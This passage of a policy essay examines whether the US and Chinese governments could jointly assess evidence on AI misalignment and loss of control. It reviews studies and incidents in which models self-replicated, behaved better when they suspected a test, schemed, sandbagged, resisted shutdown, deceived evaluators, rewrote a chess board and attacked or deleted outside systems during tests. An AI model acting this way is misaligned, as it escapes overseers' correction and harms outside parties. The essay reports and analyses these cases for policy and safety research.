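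In a comparable run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes Google's explanation more convincing than the before-and-after figures alone would. Still, this was one small run, and it concerned cheating on tasks, not attacks on outsiders. Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also reports that the finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it.

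Outsiders can check these experiments to very different degrees. Anthropic published the code for the blackmail study, and anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, so a laboratory in either country could repeat the study's test of that model without asking permission. UK AISI's 100 exercises required full access to the models' reasoning and to versions without hacking filters, which developers grant only to trusted testers. Only Google has the record of its training run, but a Chinese developer could apply the same penalty to a small model of its own and see whether that model also stopped mentioning its shortcuts. This would be better evidence than a copy of Google's data.

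### Results from Chinese laboratories

Chinese institutions have studied several of the same problems. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) tested models from both countries in seven areas of risk and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Green means developers can manage the risk in routine use, yellow means the model needs stronger safeguards, and red means developers should suspend its development or release.

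No model reached the red zone in any area. On both strategic deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone. The laboratory published these results in July 2025, and the models it tested are much less capable than those of late 2026. Its zones remain useful as a Chinese description of what would count as too dangerous, but two governments would have to agree on the thresholds before approving a finding that used them.

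In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI models had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. They gave two models the tools to operate a computer and told them to make copies of themselves. Meta's Llama model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model in 90%. In a 2025 follow-up, *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention*, the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves.

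These models had access to their own files and did not have to defeat any security. The Fudan experiments show that a model can carry out the steps of copying itself, but not that it could copy itself out of a guarded data center or would try without instructions. Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control requires much more than a second copy running on the researchers' own machine. American scientists can easily repeat the original experiment because the weights of both models (the files that contain what a model has learned) are public.

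The best overlap between the two countries concerns how models behave during tests. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at Fudan, observed that a reasoning model sometimes recognized a safety test without any hint and then behaved more safely. When they compared a range of models on standard safety tests, reasoning models recognized the tests 16% more often than others, and in some comparisons the largest models changed their behavior over 30% more than smaller ones.

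The Fudan team used ordinary safety questions, Lynch and colleagues used a staged office scenario, and the British institute used hacking exercises. All three found that suspicion of a test was associated with better behavior in models from both countries. Their results do not show how large the effect would be in an untested model, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate it from real improvement in safety. But the evidence would support a modest statement, such as "some AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so test results can misstate the risk", without either government having to trust the other's findings.

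The incidents are more alarming than this, but they would be harder to get through an approval session. Every developer in the cases disclosed between July and October is American. The US government would have reason to resist a list that made its companies look uniquely careless, since the list may only reflect which companies disclose their failures. Negotiators could ask Chinese developers to search their test records as Anthropic did, or they could run the same exercises on downloadable models from both countries and let each side keep a full copy of the results.

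## Where scientific agreement on misalignment ends

The tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026 leave little doubt about what some AI models did, but researchers disagree about what to infer from it. An agent's attack on a stranger's software during a test is evidence of future loss of control only if the agent would behave similarly elsewhere, more capable systems would too, and safeguards would fail to stop them. Researchers dispute whether each of these conditions holds, and some deny that anyone can put a probability on loss of control.

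### Do tests reveal stable aims or a role?

The best-known criticism comes from inside the UK AI Security Institute, which later reported the worst of the 2026 incidents. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Observers took this as a new phrase, but nobody had worked out how often such pairs would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs.

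Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 is widely reported to have deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out, but the researcher had suggested using the site and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad. Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's result for one model, OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

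Their deeper objection is that the experiments may not measure self-preservation. When a model has orders both to finish a task no matter what and to shut down, it may waver between them. They propose a harmless comparison, in which a model has orders to recommend one dessert and information that another is better. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result is weak evidence of self-preservation. They also compare a model to an actor who betrays his friends on stage, which is no evidence of how he treats them at home.

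How damaging this is depends on the claim. Estimating how often models misbehave requires a proper control condition, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model always follows its rules. The comparison to actors is also limited, because an AI agent playing a hacker may have a live internet connection, as several did in 2026, while an actor playing a gangster carries a fake gun. People whose systems the agent enters have little reason to care whether it was playing a role.

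Later experiments have better controls. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which they could switch individual influences on and off. Giving a model a long-term goal increased scheming more than anything else they varied, though some scheming remained without one. They kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so the results show what makes scheming more common but not how common it is in ordinary use. They also tested older models.

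A more detailed picture of how one model weighs a goal against a harm comes from Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They studied Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older Chinese model that anyone can download. They first asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms would be more severe, and turned the answers into two scales. Then they made it choose between committing a harm and losing a goal. Their hypothesis was roughly:

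log-odds of choosing the harm = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm)

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers fitted to the data. This sum explained more than half of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting. Placing the choice in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, but mostly preserved the ranking of the conflicts by risk.

These choices were too regular to be noise, and for this model at least, fiction did not produce the harmful answers. But the researchers supplied the goals. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring a model's values and preferences to stay stable across situations and over time before it can be said to have a character of its own. Nobody has shown such stability for a harmful aim that a model was not given. Even in the British incident, investigators thought the agent was simply trying to finish its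 task. A finding for governments can avoid this dispute by describing what models did and leaving out their aims.

### Do the findings carry over to stronger systems?

Summerfield and colleagues concede that their comparison with apes fails here, because AI systems become more capable every few months. But they argue that a system's ability to scheme is separate from its tendency to do so, and that nobody knows whether the two grow together. The British institute's simulated hacking exercises support their argument, since attack rates fell sharply between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newer models but rose between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

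Jaipersaud and Creager offer one reason why reassuring results from a weak model may not last. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

rate of harmful actions = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A model that acts harmfully in 10% of runs might always reach a decision and refuse nine times in ten, or it might get lost in 80% of runs and choose harm in half of the rest. If the second model became capable enough to never get lost but kept the same preferences, it would act harmfully in 50% of runs. When Jaipersaud and Creager made Qwen find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, its rate of harmful action was low mostly because many runs never reached a decision. They didn't test whether a stronger model would act harmfully more often.

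In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) expect a different kind of failure. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the errors into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They call variance's share of the total error "incoherence", which is zero for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and high for one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

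Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, loss of control should worry governments less. A system that pursues nothing consistently would probably not keep resisting its operators, though it could still do a lot of damage before they stopped it.

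Critics say the experiments cannot support such a broad forecast. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the technical definition of incoherence is not what most people mean by the word. A model could vary in its exam answers and still pursue one aim when given a job. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that other explanations also fit the data. One possibility is that models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues partly answer this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question and finding the longer ones still less consistent.

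The British replays are a counterexample. When restarted late in its task, Mythos 5 attacked the outside project in every sample, even though it had already reasoned and acted at length. This is one model in one situation, so it doesn't refute the general trend. But scientists writing an assessment could not tell governments that the failures of advanced systems will be mostly random.

### Will safeguards keep pace?

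*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for confidence that misalignment can be managed. In this paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organizations will give AI systems important decisions only after the systems have proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also argue that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem". If a misaligned system still got through, it would meet the same defenses as a human attacker, such as well-secured networks and protected infrastructure.

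The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon far exceeds human abilities, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that monitoring and similar controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they provide more time, but it expects them to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources and that a company knows which of its own tools to trust. An intelligence agency cannot assume this, because an employee might be a foreign spy however good its computer security is. In the project's view, a very capable AI system would present the same problem, so its developers would need to know that it was on their side.

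The events of 2026 count partly against each position. Narayanan and Kapoor expected systems to earn access to the real world step by step, but agents reached real companies while they were still being tested, in some cases because someone had set up the test incorrectly. But ordinary vigilance sometimes worked, as when the volunteer whom Mythos 5 tried to manipulate refused its code. All of the agents were far less capable than the systems *AI 2027* warns about, so the incidents do not show whether controls would hold against those systems.

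Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also depends on work that governments have not yet done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up about misuse, describes schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended and calls the government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Narayanan and Kapoor had counted on the same kinds of defenses to contain a misaligned system.

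The two sides set out their disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think other controls will help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved, while the *AI 2027* group thinks this is true only for weaker systems. The systems that would settle the question do not exist yet, so the US and Chinese governments have little to gain from negotiating a sentence about it in a scientific assessment.

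### Can anyone give a probability?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the two governments' experts would have no sound basis for estimating the chance of catastrophic loss of control by 2035. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules and the deck, but catastrophic loss of control has no record of similar cases and no precise model of how it would happen. Forecasters have only their personal judgment to go on, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

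They also call the risk "speculative", because the true risk might be zero and research could show that. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The estimate was uncertain because measurements of the asteroid's path were imprecise, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about events that have not happened yet, so more observation would not remove it.

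The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, noting that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over a person's yearly risk of dying in one. The project also cites early 2020, when some commentators dismissed a pandemic as speculative because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. It argues that treating a risk as absent because nobody can measure it leads to disasters.

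That is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't establish a probability. A rough guess can be enough to justify buying insurance, but an approved summary has to show how the evidence leads to any probability it states. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore decisive for such summaries for now. Officials would still be wrong to take the lack of a figure as a sign that the risk is small.

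### What climate scientists have that AI researchers lack

The IPCC can say that a cause of warming is "very likely" because climate scientists can measure temperature the same way in Beijing and Boston. Research on AI misalignment lacks that kind of evidence. Its results depend on the scenario and on the definition of harm, as the two very different rates for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

Climate researchers also have thermometer readings from many parts of the world going back to the nineteenth century, which let them find errors such as the omission of sulfate pollution from early models. AI researchers have no past loss of control to check forecasts against, and developers replace models before anyone can study them for long. Two of the most carefully controlled papers of 2026, *SchemeArena* and a study by Jaipersaud and Creager, tested models that were already old.

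Climate modeling centers in many countries, including the United States and China, run the same experiments on their models and compare the results. If one center's model gives an odd result, the others can look for the reason. The most capable AI models, by contrast, belong to private companies, and only a few outsiders can test them with the safeguards removed. Some AI models also behave better when they seem to recognize a test, a problem climate scientists don't face because measuring the atmosphere doesn't change how it behaves.

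This comparison is with the strongest part of climate science, the finding that people have warmed the planet. The IPCC also assesses topics with much thinner evidence, and in 2018 it lowered one confidence rating because only one paper supported the finding. Many results about misalignment also rest on one study of a few models, so the IPCC's more tentative findings are a better guide for AI.

### What scientists have already signed

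*AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* disagree about the next few decades as much as any two works in the debate. The two teams nevertheless published a joint text in Asterisk, which grew out of a July 2025 workshop where several of them looked for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They agree that alignment is unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned, "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They advise treating every system as possibly misaligned and not giving AI control of critical systems.

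Kapoor was also in the writing group of the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Skeptics of catastrophic risk therefore took part in the report, though they may not agree with every sentence.

Chinese and Western scientists have also signed statements outside any official assessment. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao were among the signatories. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, which had Chinese and Western contributors, set priorities for research on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. It treats control as an open research problem, which fits the view that current methods can't guarantee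 it, but doesn't estimate how likely failure is.

These lists of names cannot show what most researchers think. Organizers invite people who already care about the subject, and someone who considers it a distraction is unlikely to attend or sign. Nobody publishes how many refused. The same people appear repeatedly, so three statements do not represent three independent groups. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in the research, where a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers that claim to find scheming. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI come from a wider range of countries and fields, but there are only 40 of them, and the UN did not choose them at random.

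Estimating what the field believes would require defining the field, surveying a random sample of it and reporting the response rate. The joint statements don't provide such an estimate, but they are useful to negotiators because they show that respected scientists in both countries, and on both sides of the dispute about catastrophe, can sign certain sentences.

### Six sentences in a mock approval

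Suppose American and Chinese delegations met to approve six draft sentences, with scientists present to defend the evidence. No assessment body has graded these sentences, so the ratings below are the author's judgment, using the IPCC's terms. The final column is a guess about what would remain after negotiation.

| Draft sentence | Evidence; agreement | Confidence | Wording likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
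| AI models have taken harmful actions their operators did not intend. | Robust; high | Very high | During tests, some AI models have taken actions against outside organizations that their operators did not intend. |
| Some models behave differently when they detect a test. | Medium; high | High | Some AI models behave differently when their output indicates that they are in a test, so results can misstate risk. |
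| No current method guarantees intended behavior. | Medium; high | High | Current methods reduce unintended behavior but cannot guarantee that highly autonomous AI systems behave as intended. |
| Abilities relevant to loss of control are growing. | Medium; high | High | Some abilities that could help AI systems avoid oversight, including long autonomous work, have increased. |
| Current systems cannot escape human control lastingly. | Limited; medium | Low | As of [date], there is no public record of an AI system over which people could not regain control. |
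| Catastrophic loss of control is likely within a stated period. | Limited; low | None assigned | Experts disagree about how likely catastrophic loss of control is, and there is no accepted method of estimating it. |

**Harmful actions.** Several companies and a British government institute have disclosed such cases, including one in which a model deleted a real company's records. An American delegate could object that most of the agents had been told to hack something and that the institute had switched off the filters against hacking. The scientists could answer that nobody had authorized attacks on outsiders. Calling all the cases "harmful" would be harder to defend, because the institute found no damage in its own case. The delegations would probably drop the word and add that the events happened in tests, leaving a true sentence that sounds less serious than the evidence behind it.

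**Behavior in tests.** Chinese, American and British researchers have found this pattern. It rates high rather than very high because they have struggled to separate the effect of recognizing a test from other differences between models. A delegate who had read Summerfield and colleagues would challenge the word "detect". They point out that a program trained to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones does not know whether its own computer is indoors. The scientists could answer this objection by referring to what a model writes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a stronger claim, that leading systems are increasingly able to produce misleading results "that would favour their continued operation". The scientists would find this harder to defend, since a delegate could ask how anyone knows that this was the purpose.

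Both camps in the Asterisk text could accept a statement that no existing method guarantees an AI system will behave as intended. The UN panel adds that there is growing evidence of AI systems violating instructions. But a delegate could object that no branch of engineering offers guarantees, and ask what existing methods do achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training with reducing harmful and biased outputs, so the scientists would have grounds to accept a clause that acknowledges this benefit.

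This draft would be easier to approve than "current methods cannot guarantee that advanced AI stays under human control". Whether AI behaves as intended depends on alignment, which both camps call unsolved. Whether humans keep control also depends on monitoring, network security and the ability to switch a system off, and the camps disagree about how much these safeguards will help. A delegation could use that disagreement to weaken a sentence about control, but not one about intended behavior.

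**Growing abilities.** The programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete roughly tripled in length in the year before the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and models also got better at recognizing when they are being tested. A delegate could object that programming is not the same as escaping control and that, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, good scores on neat test problems often fail to carry over to real work. Naming the specific abilities answers the first objection, and saying only that they "could help" allows for the second. The delegations would also prefer "have increased" to "are growing", because the present tense suggests a forecast and Bengio and colleagues think progress could slow before 2030.

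**No lasting escape.** Both governments might like this draft best, since it reassures the public and blames nobody, but it has the weakest support of the first five. People regained control in the known incidents, but that doesn't show that no current system could escape for good. A Chinese delegate could fairly ask how anyone outside an American company would know what its unreleased models can do. The scientists should insist on replacing the claim about what systems can do with a dated statement about the public record. That statement would deserve high confidence on the day of approval, though one incident could make it false.

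The claim that misalignment is likely to cause a catastrophe has limited evidence and low agreement behind it, so the IPCC's guidance allows no confidence level for it. Either delegation could get the sentence struck out by asking which data support the word "likely". The scientists should therefore have a replacement ready. If the delegations deleted the sentence without replacing it, the summary would contain only five statements about tests, methods and abilities, and an official reading it might conclude that the experts saw no danger of catastrophe.

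## Parallel national reviews in Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments could each publish their own assessment of AI risk, and the points on which the two documents agreed would become the shared finding. This would not require a joint body, a joint signature, or a meeting of delegations to approve a text. It would require both governments to publish, however, and the United States has published very little about loss of control, while China has published a good deal.

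### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In the first version, TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans (reproduced in English in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). In version 2.0, issued in 2025, it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and see growing concern about loss of control in version 2.0.

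TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is more concrete. It says that models trying to finish a task may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse after recognizing a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real systems. It says these cases raise doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI and whether safety tests are valid. The preface adds that people should watch whether AI's development will outrun human foresight and control.

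TC260 attributes these cases only to "industry reports", but they closely resemble the shutdown experiments and the 2026 incidents that American companies and researchers disclosed. If an American review cited the same cases, the two governments would be agreeing about the same evidence without either having confirmed it independently. The committee also treats escape from human control as a possibility and ranks promoting AI innovation as its first priority. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

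#### Who wrote it and what force it has

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, guided the drafting of versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national computer emergency response center led the work on version 2.0, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the contributors to version 3.0 as the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the regulator's own data and technology center, and unnamed research institutes and companies.

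The framework is guidance, not binding law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in a state television interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can still use it as a standard when they supervise companies. It is less clear whether the framework represents Beijing's views. Xinhua presents version 3.0 as the committee's publication, but China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says the Chinese government issued it. Officials could use the first description to distance themselves from a sentence in the framework, or the second to stand by it.

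The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main role so far has been to represent Chinese experts abroad. Xinhua does not mention it among the drafters of version 3.0. The association would be well suited to exchanging drafts with American scientists, but a text it wrote would carry less official weight than one drafted under the regulator's guidance.

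### What the United States has published

The closest American equivalent to a national AI assessor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 model assessments, and every major American developer of advanced AI was taking part voluntarily, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

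The center has published some of its work. NIST lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a report, NIST AI 800-4, that uses workshops and a literature review to describe the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. The report resembles a scientific assessment in method but not in scope.

By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST opened a separate evaluation platform in July, but it grades performance in selected areas.

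In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up the main federal assessment of advanced models, a classified process for measuring their cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the lack of outside validation. Even if declassified, the assessment would mostly cover what models can do in a cyberattack, not whether people can keep them under control. In August, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

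No public US document now in force appears to state loss of control as a finding. Three texts come near it:

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110, whose official text is on GovInfo, included the ability to evade human control through deception in its definition of powerful "dual-use" models. This was part of a definition, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), acknowledges that developers poorly understand how advanced AI works inside and that this makes its behavior hard to predict.
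- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls on developers to monitor their models' alignment and make sure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies probably would not have promised to prevent unintended hacking unless someone thought it could happen. But their promise is not a finding that it can, and a later official could say that the government had merely welcomed a sensible precaution.

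### The texts side by side

The table paraphrases TC260's Chinese text and the nearest American passages.

| Subject | China's Framework 3.0 | Closest US text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The reasoning of AI algorithms is opaque, so their outputs can be hard to predict and explain. | AI Action Plan: developers poorly understand how advanced models work, which makes their behavior hard to predict. | In substance |
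| Entering outside systems | Some models have broken out of tests and entered real systems. | White House accord: companies should ensure that models do not enter systems in unintended ways. | In substance on the danger; only China states that it has happened |
| Alignment | Insufficient alignment in training can leave models without reliable safety rules. | White House accord: companies should monitor alignment in training and deployment. | Only in wording |
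| Deceiving evaluators | Models may deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. | No public equivalent found | Not at all |
| Escape from human control | AI may escape human control, and people must ensure that it never does. | No public equivalent now in force found | Not at all |

The first row is the strongest match, but neither government presents it as a statement about loss of control. It would support a common finding that developers cannot fully explain or predict what advanced AI will do. This is a weaker claim than "current methods cannot guarantee that advanced AI stays under human control", because an operator can stop an unpredictable system if the off switch works. But it is one reason why nobody can offer that guarantee.

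Alignment, for example, means different things in the two countries. TC260 also applies the word to values, warning that false or biased training data can impair a model's value alignment and even lead it to produce illegal content, much of which would be lawful in the United States. The AI Action Plan asks the Commerce Department's center to check Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Both governments could therefore report that "alignment remains unsolved" when each was partly objecting to the other's politics.

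Researchers usually use "super intelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, but the White House uses it for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. A literal Chinese translation could therefore make an American finding about today's chatbots look like speculation about the distant future. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump, in his order on the new name, keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and asks for a new one within 60 days. The two governments also use different names for their dialogue on AI.

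### How parallel reviews could work

The governments would start by agreeing on a list of about six questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers possible headings, including system evaluations, loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for evaluation. The questions need to be specific. If the list asked how AI should stay under human control, both governments could answer with a principle, as TC260 already has. They would find it harder to avoid the evidence if it asked how often models had exceeded their instructions in tests and which safeguards had stopped them.

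The list should define its main terms in English and Chinese. For loss of control, it could use three grades proposed by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. The grades are based on an event's severity and duration: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Each government would have to say which grade its answer covers, so readers would not mistake a finding about a brief incident for one about permanent loss of control.

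Each side would then draft its review alone, using the IPCC's terms for evidence, agreement and confidence so that readers could compare the ratings. The group behind Framework 3.0 could write the Chinese review, but it would have to cite studies instead of "industry reports". Choosing who writes the American review is harder. The Commerce Department's center has tested the models but is short of leadership and independence. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, could write a more credible review, but the administration could easily say that the Academies did not speak for the government.

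About two months before publication, the governments would exchange drafts. Each would comment in writing on the other's evidence and decide for itself what to change in its own draft. Both would have to publish the comments they received and their replies, as the IPCC does after finishing a report. Without that requirement, an American reviewer could point out a serious error in the Chinese draft without the public ever finding out.

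If both governments published their reviews on the same day, neither could adjust its conclusions to embarrass the other. The date of TC260's annual September release would be convenient, and a new edition each year would keep the findings more current than the IPCC's cycle could.

A short note of common findings would accompany the reviews. Two scientists from each country could write it by quoting matching sentences in both languages and grading each match, as the table does. They should also include contradictions. Neither government would sign the note. If either refused to authorize it, outside researchers could make the same comparison from the published texts.

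### Would matching texts count as agreement?

Parallel reviews avoid several obstacles that a joint text would face. The Trump administration objects to global governance of AI, but here it would only have to publish an American document. Beijing is also wary of working on American terms. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and says Beijing is not receptive to a pause shaped by American companies. He was discussing a slowdown in development, which is a much larger request than a report, but a review written in Beijing would at least be on Chinese terms.

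Separate texts also keep unrelated disputes from blocking the findings. In Framework 3.0, TC260 lists interruptions in the supply of chips and software as a safety risk and blames countries that use export controls. American delegates would almost certainly reject that passage in a joint summary. With parallel reviews, Beijing could keep it and Washington could ignore it, and both reviews could still contain matching sentences about predictability.

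A government that disputes a finding at an IPCC session has to explain itself to the scientists who wrote it. In its own national review, it can leave the subject out, and readers cannot tell whether it disagreed, lacked evidence or preferred not to say. Publishing reviewers' comments would help, but a government could still answer a difficult comment evasively. In 1959, separate national statements on nuclear test detection recorded a disagreement without resolving it.

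Each government would also be tempted to focus its review on the other's AI. Washington has published a test of a Chinese model, and the incidents Beijing could most easily cite are American. Both reviews could be accurate and still contain little about the risks each government's own country was taking. The list of questions should therefore require each government to report on models developed in its own country, including any tests it cannot publish in full. Both sides would find this uncomfortable, and the United States would have to decide how much of its classified work to summarize.

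A government would find it harder to disown its own review than a UN report, because it could not object that foreigners or unfamiliar scientists had written it. A new administration could still withdraw the US review, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI, and Beijing could dismiss its review as the work of a standards committee. A foreword in which each government adopts the findings would make it more awkward to withdraw or dismiss them, but it would also bring back some of the political caution that separate drafting was meant to avoid.

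The first practical obstacle is that the US government would have to state its position publicly on loss of control, whereas Beijing could adapt a framework it already revises every year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* announces a race that the country intends to win. An official review that found serious weaknesses in control methods would conflict with both. The White House might accept a narrower review of past incidents, since the accord it signed was partly a response to them.

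## The US–China AI dialogue as a place for a joint expert group

A joint expert group would need a body to commission it and receive its text. The official US–China dialogue on AI, in place since September 2026, could do both. A joint group would tie the two governments together more closely than parallel national reviews would, but the dialogue has so far produced very little in writing.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

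When President Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry gave a more modest account, saying on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments.

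Trade negotiators then took over most of the work. A commentary from Fudan University says the previous round of AI talks had followed a diplomatic and scientific track. It attributes the change to the fact that the trade teams already meet often, and predicts that it will tilt the talks towards export controls. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of advanced models.

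The first exchange took place in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman confirmed it in a briefing mostly about tariffs and trade bodies. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, but this description doesn't indicate what the two sides discussed.

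Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and each government then issued its own statement. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, it announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had announced that the leaders agreed on the new term "Super Intelligence".

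The two governments can adopt shared wording when they want to. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that they would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Chinese officials still use almost the same phrase.

AI was one item among many in September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists it with rare earths, coal purchases, tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications.

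### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

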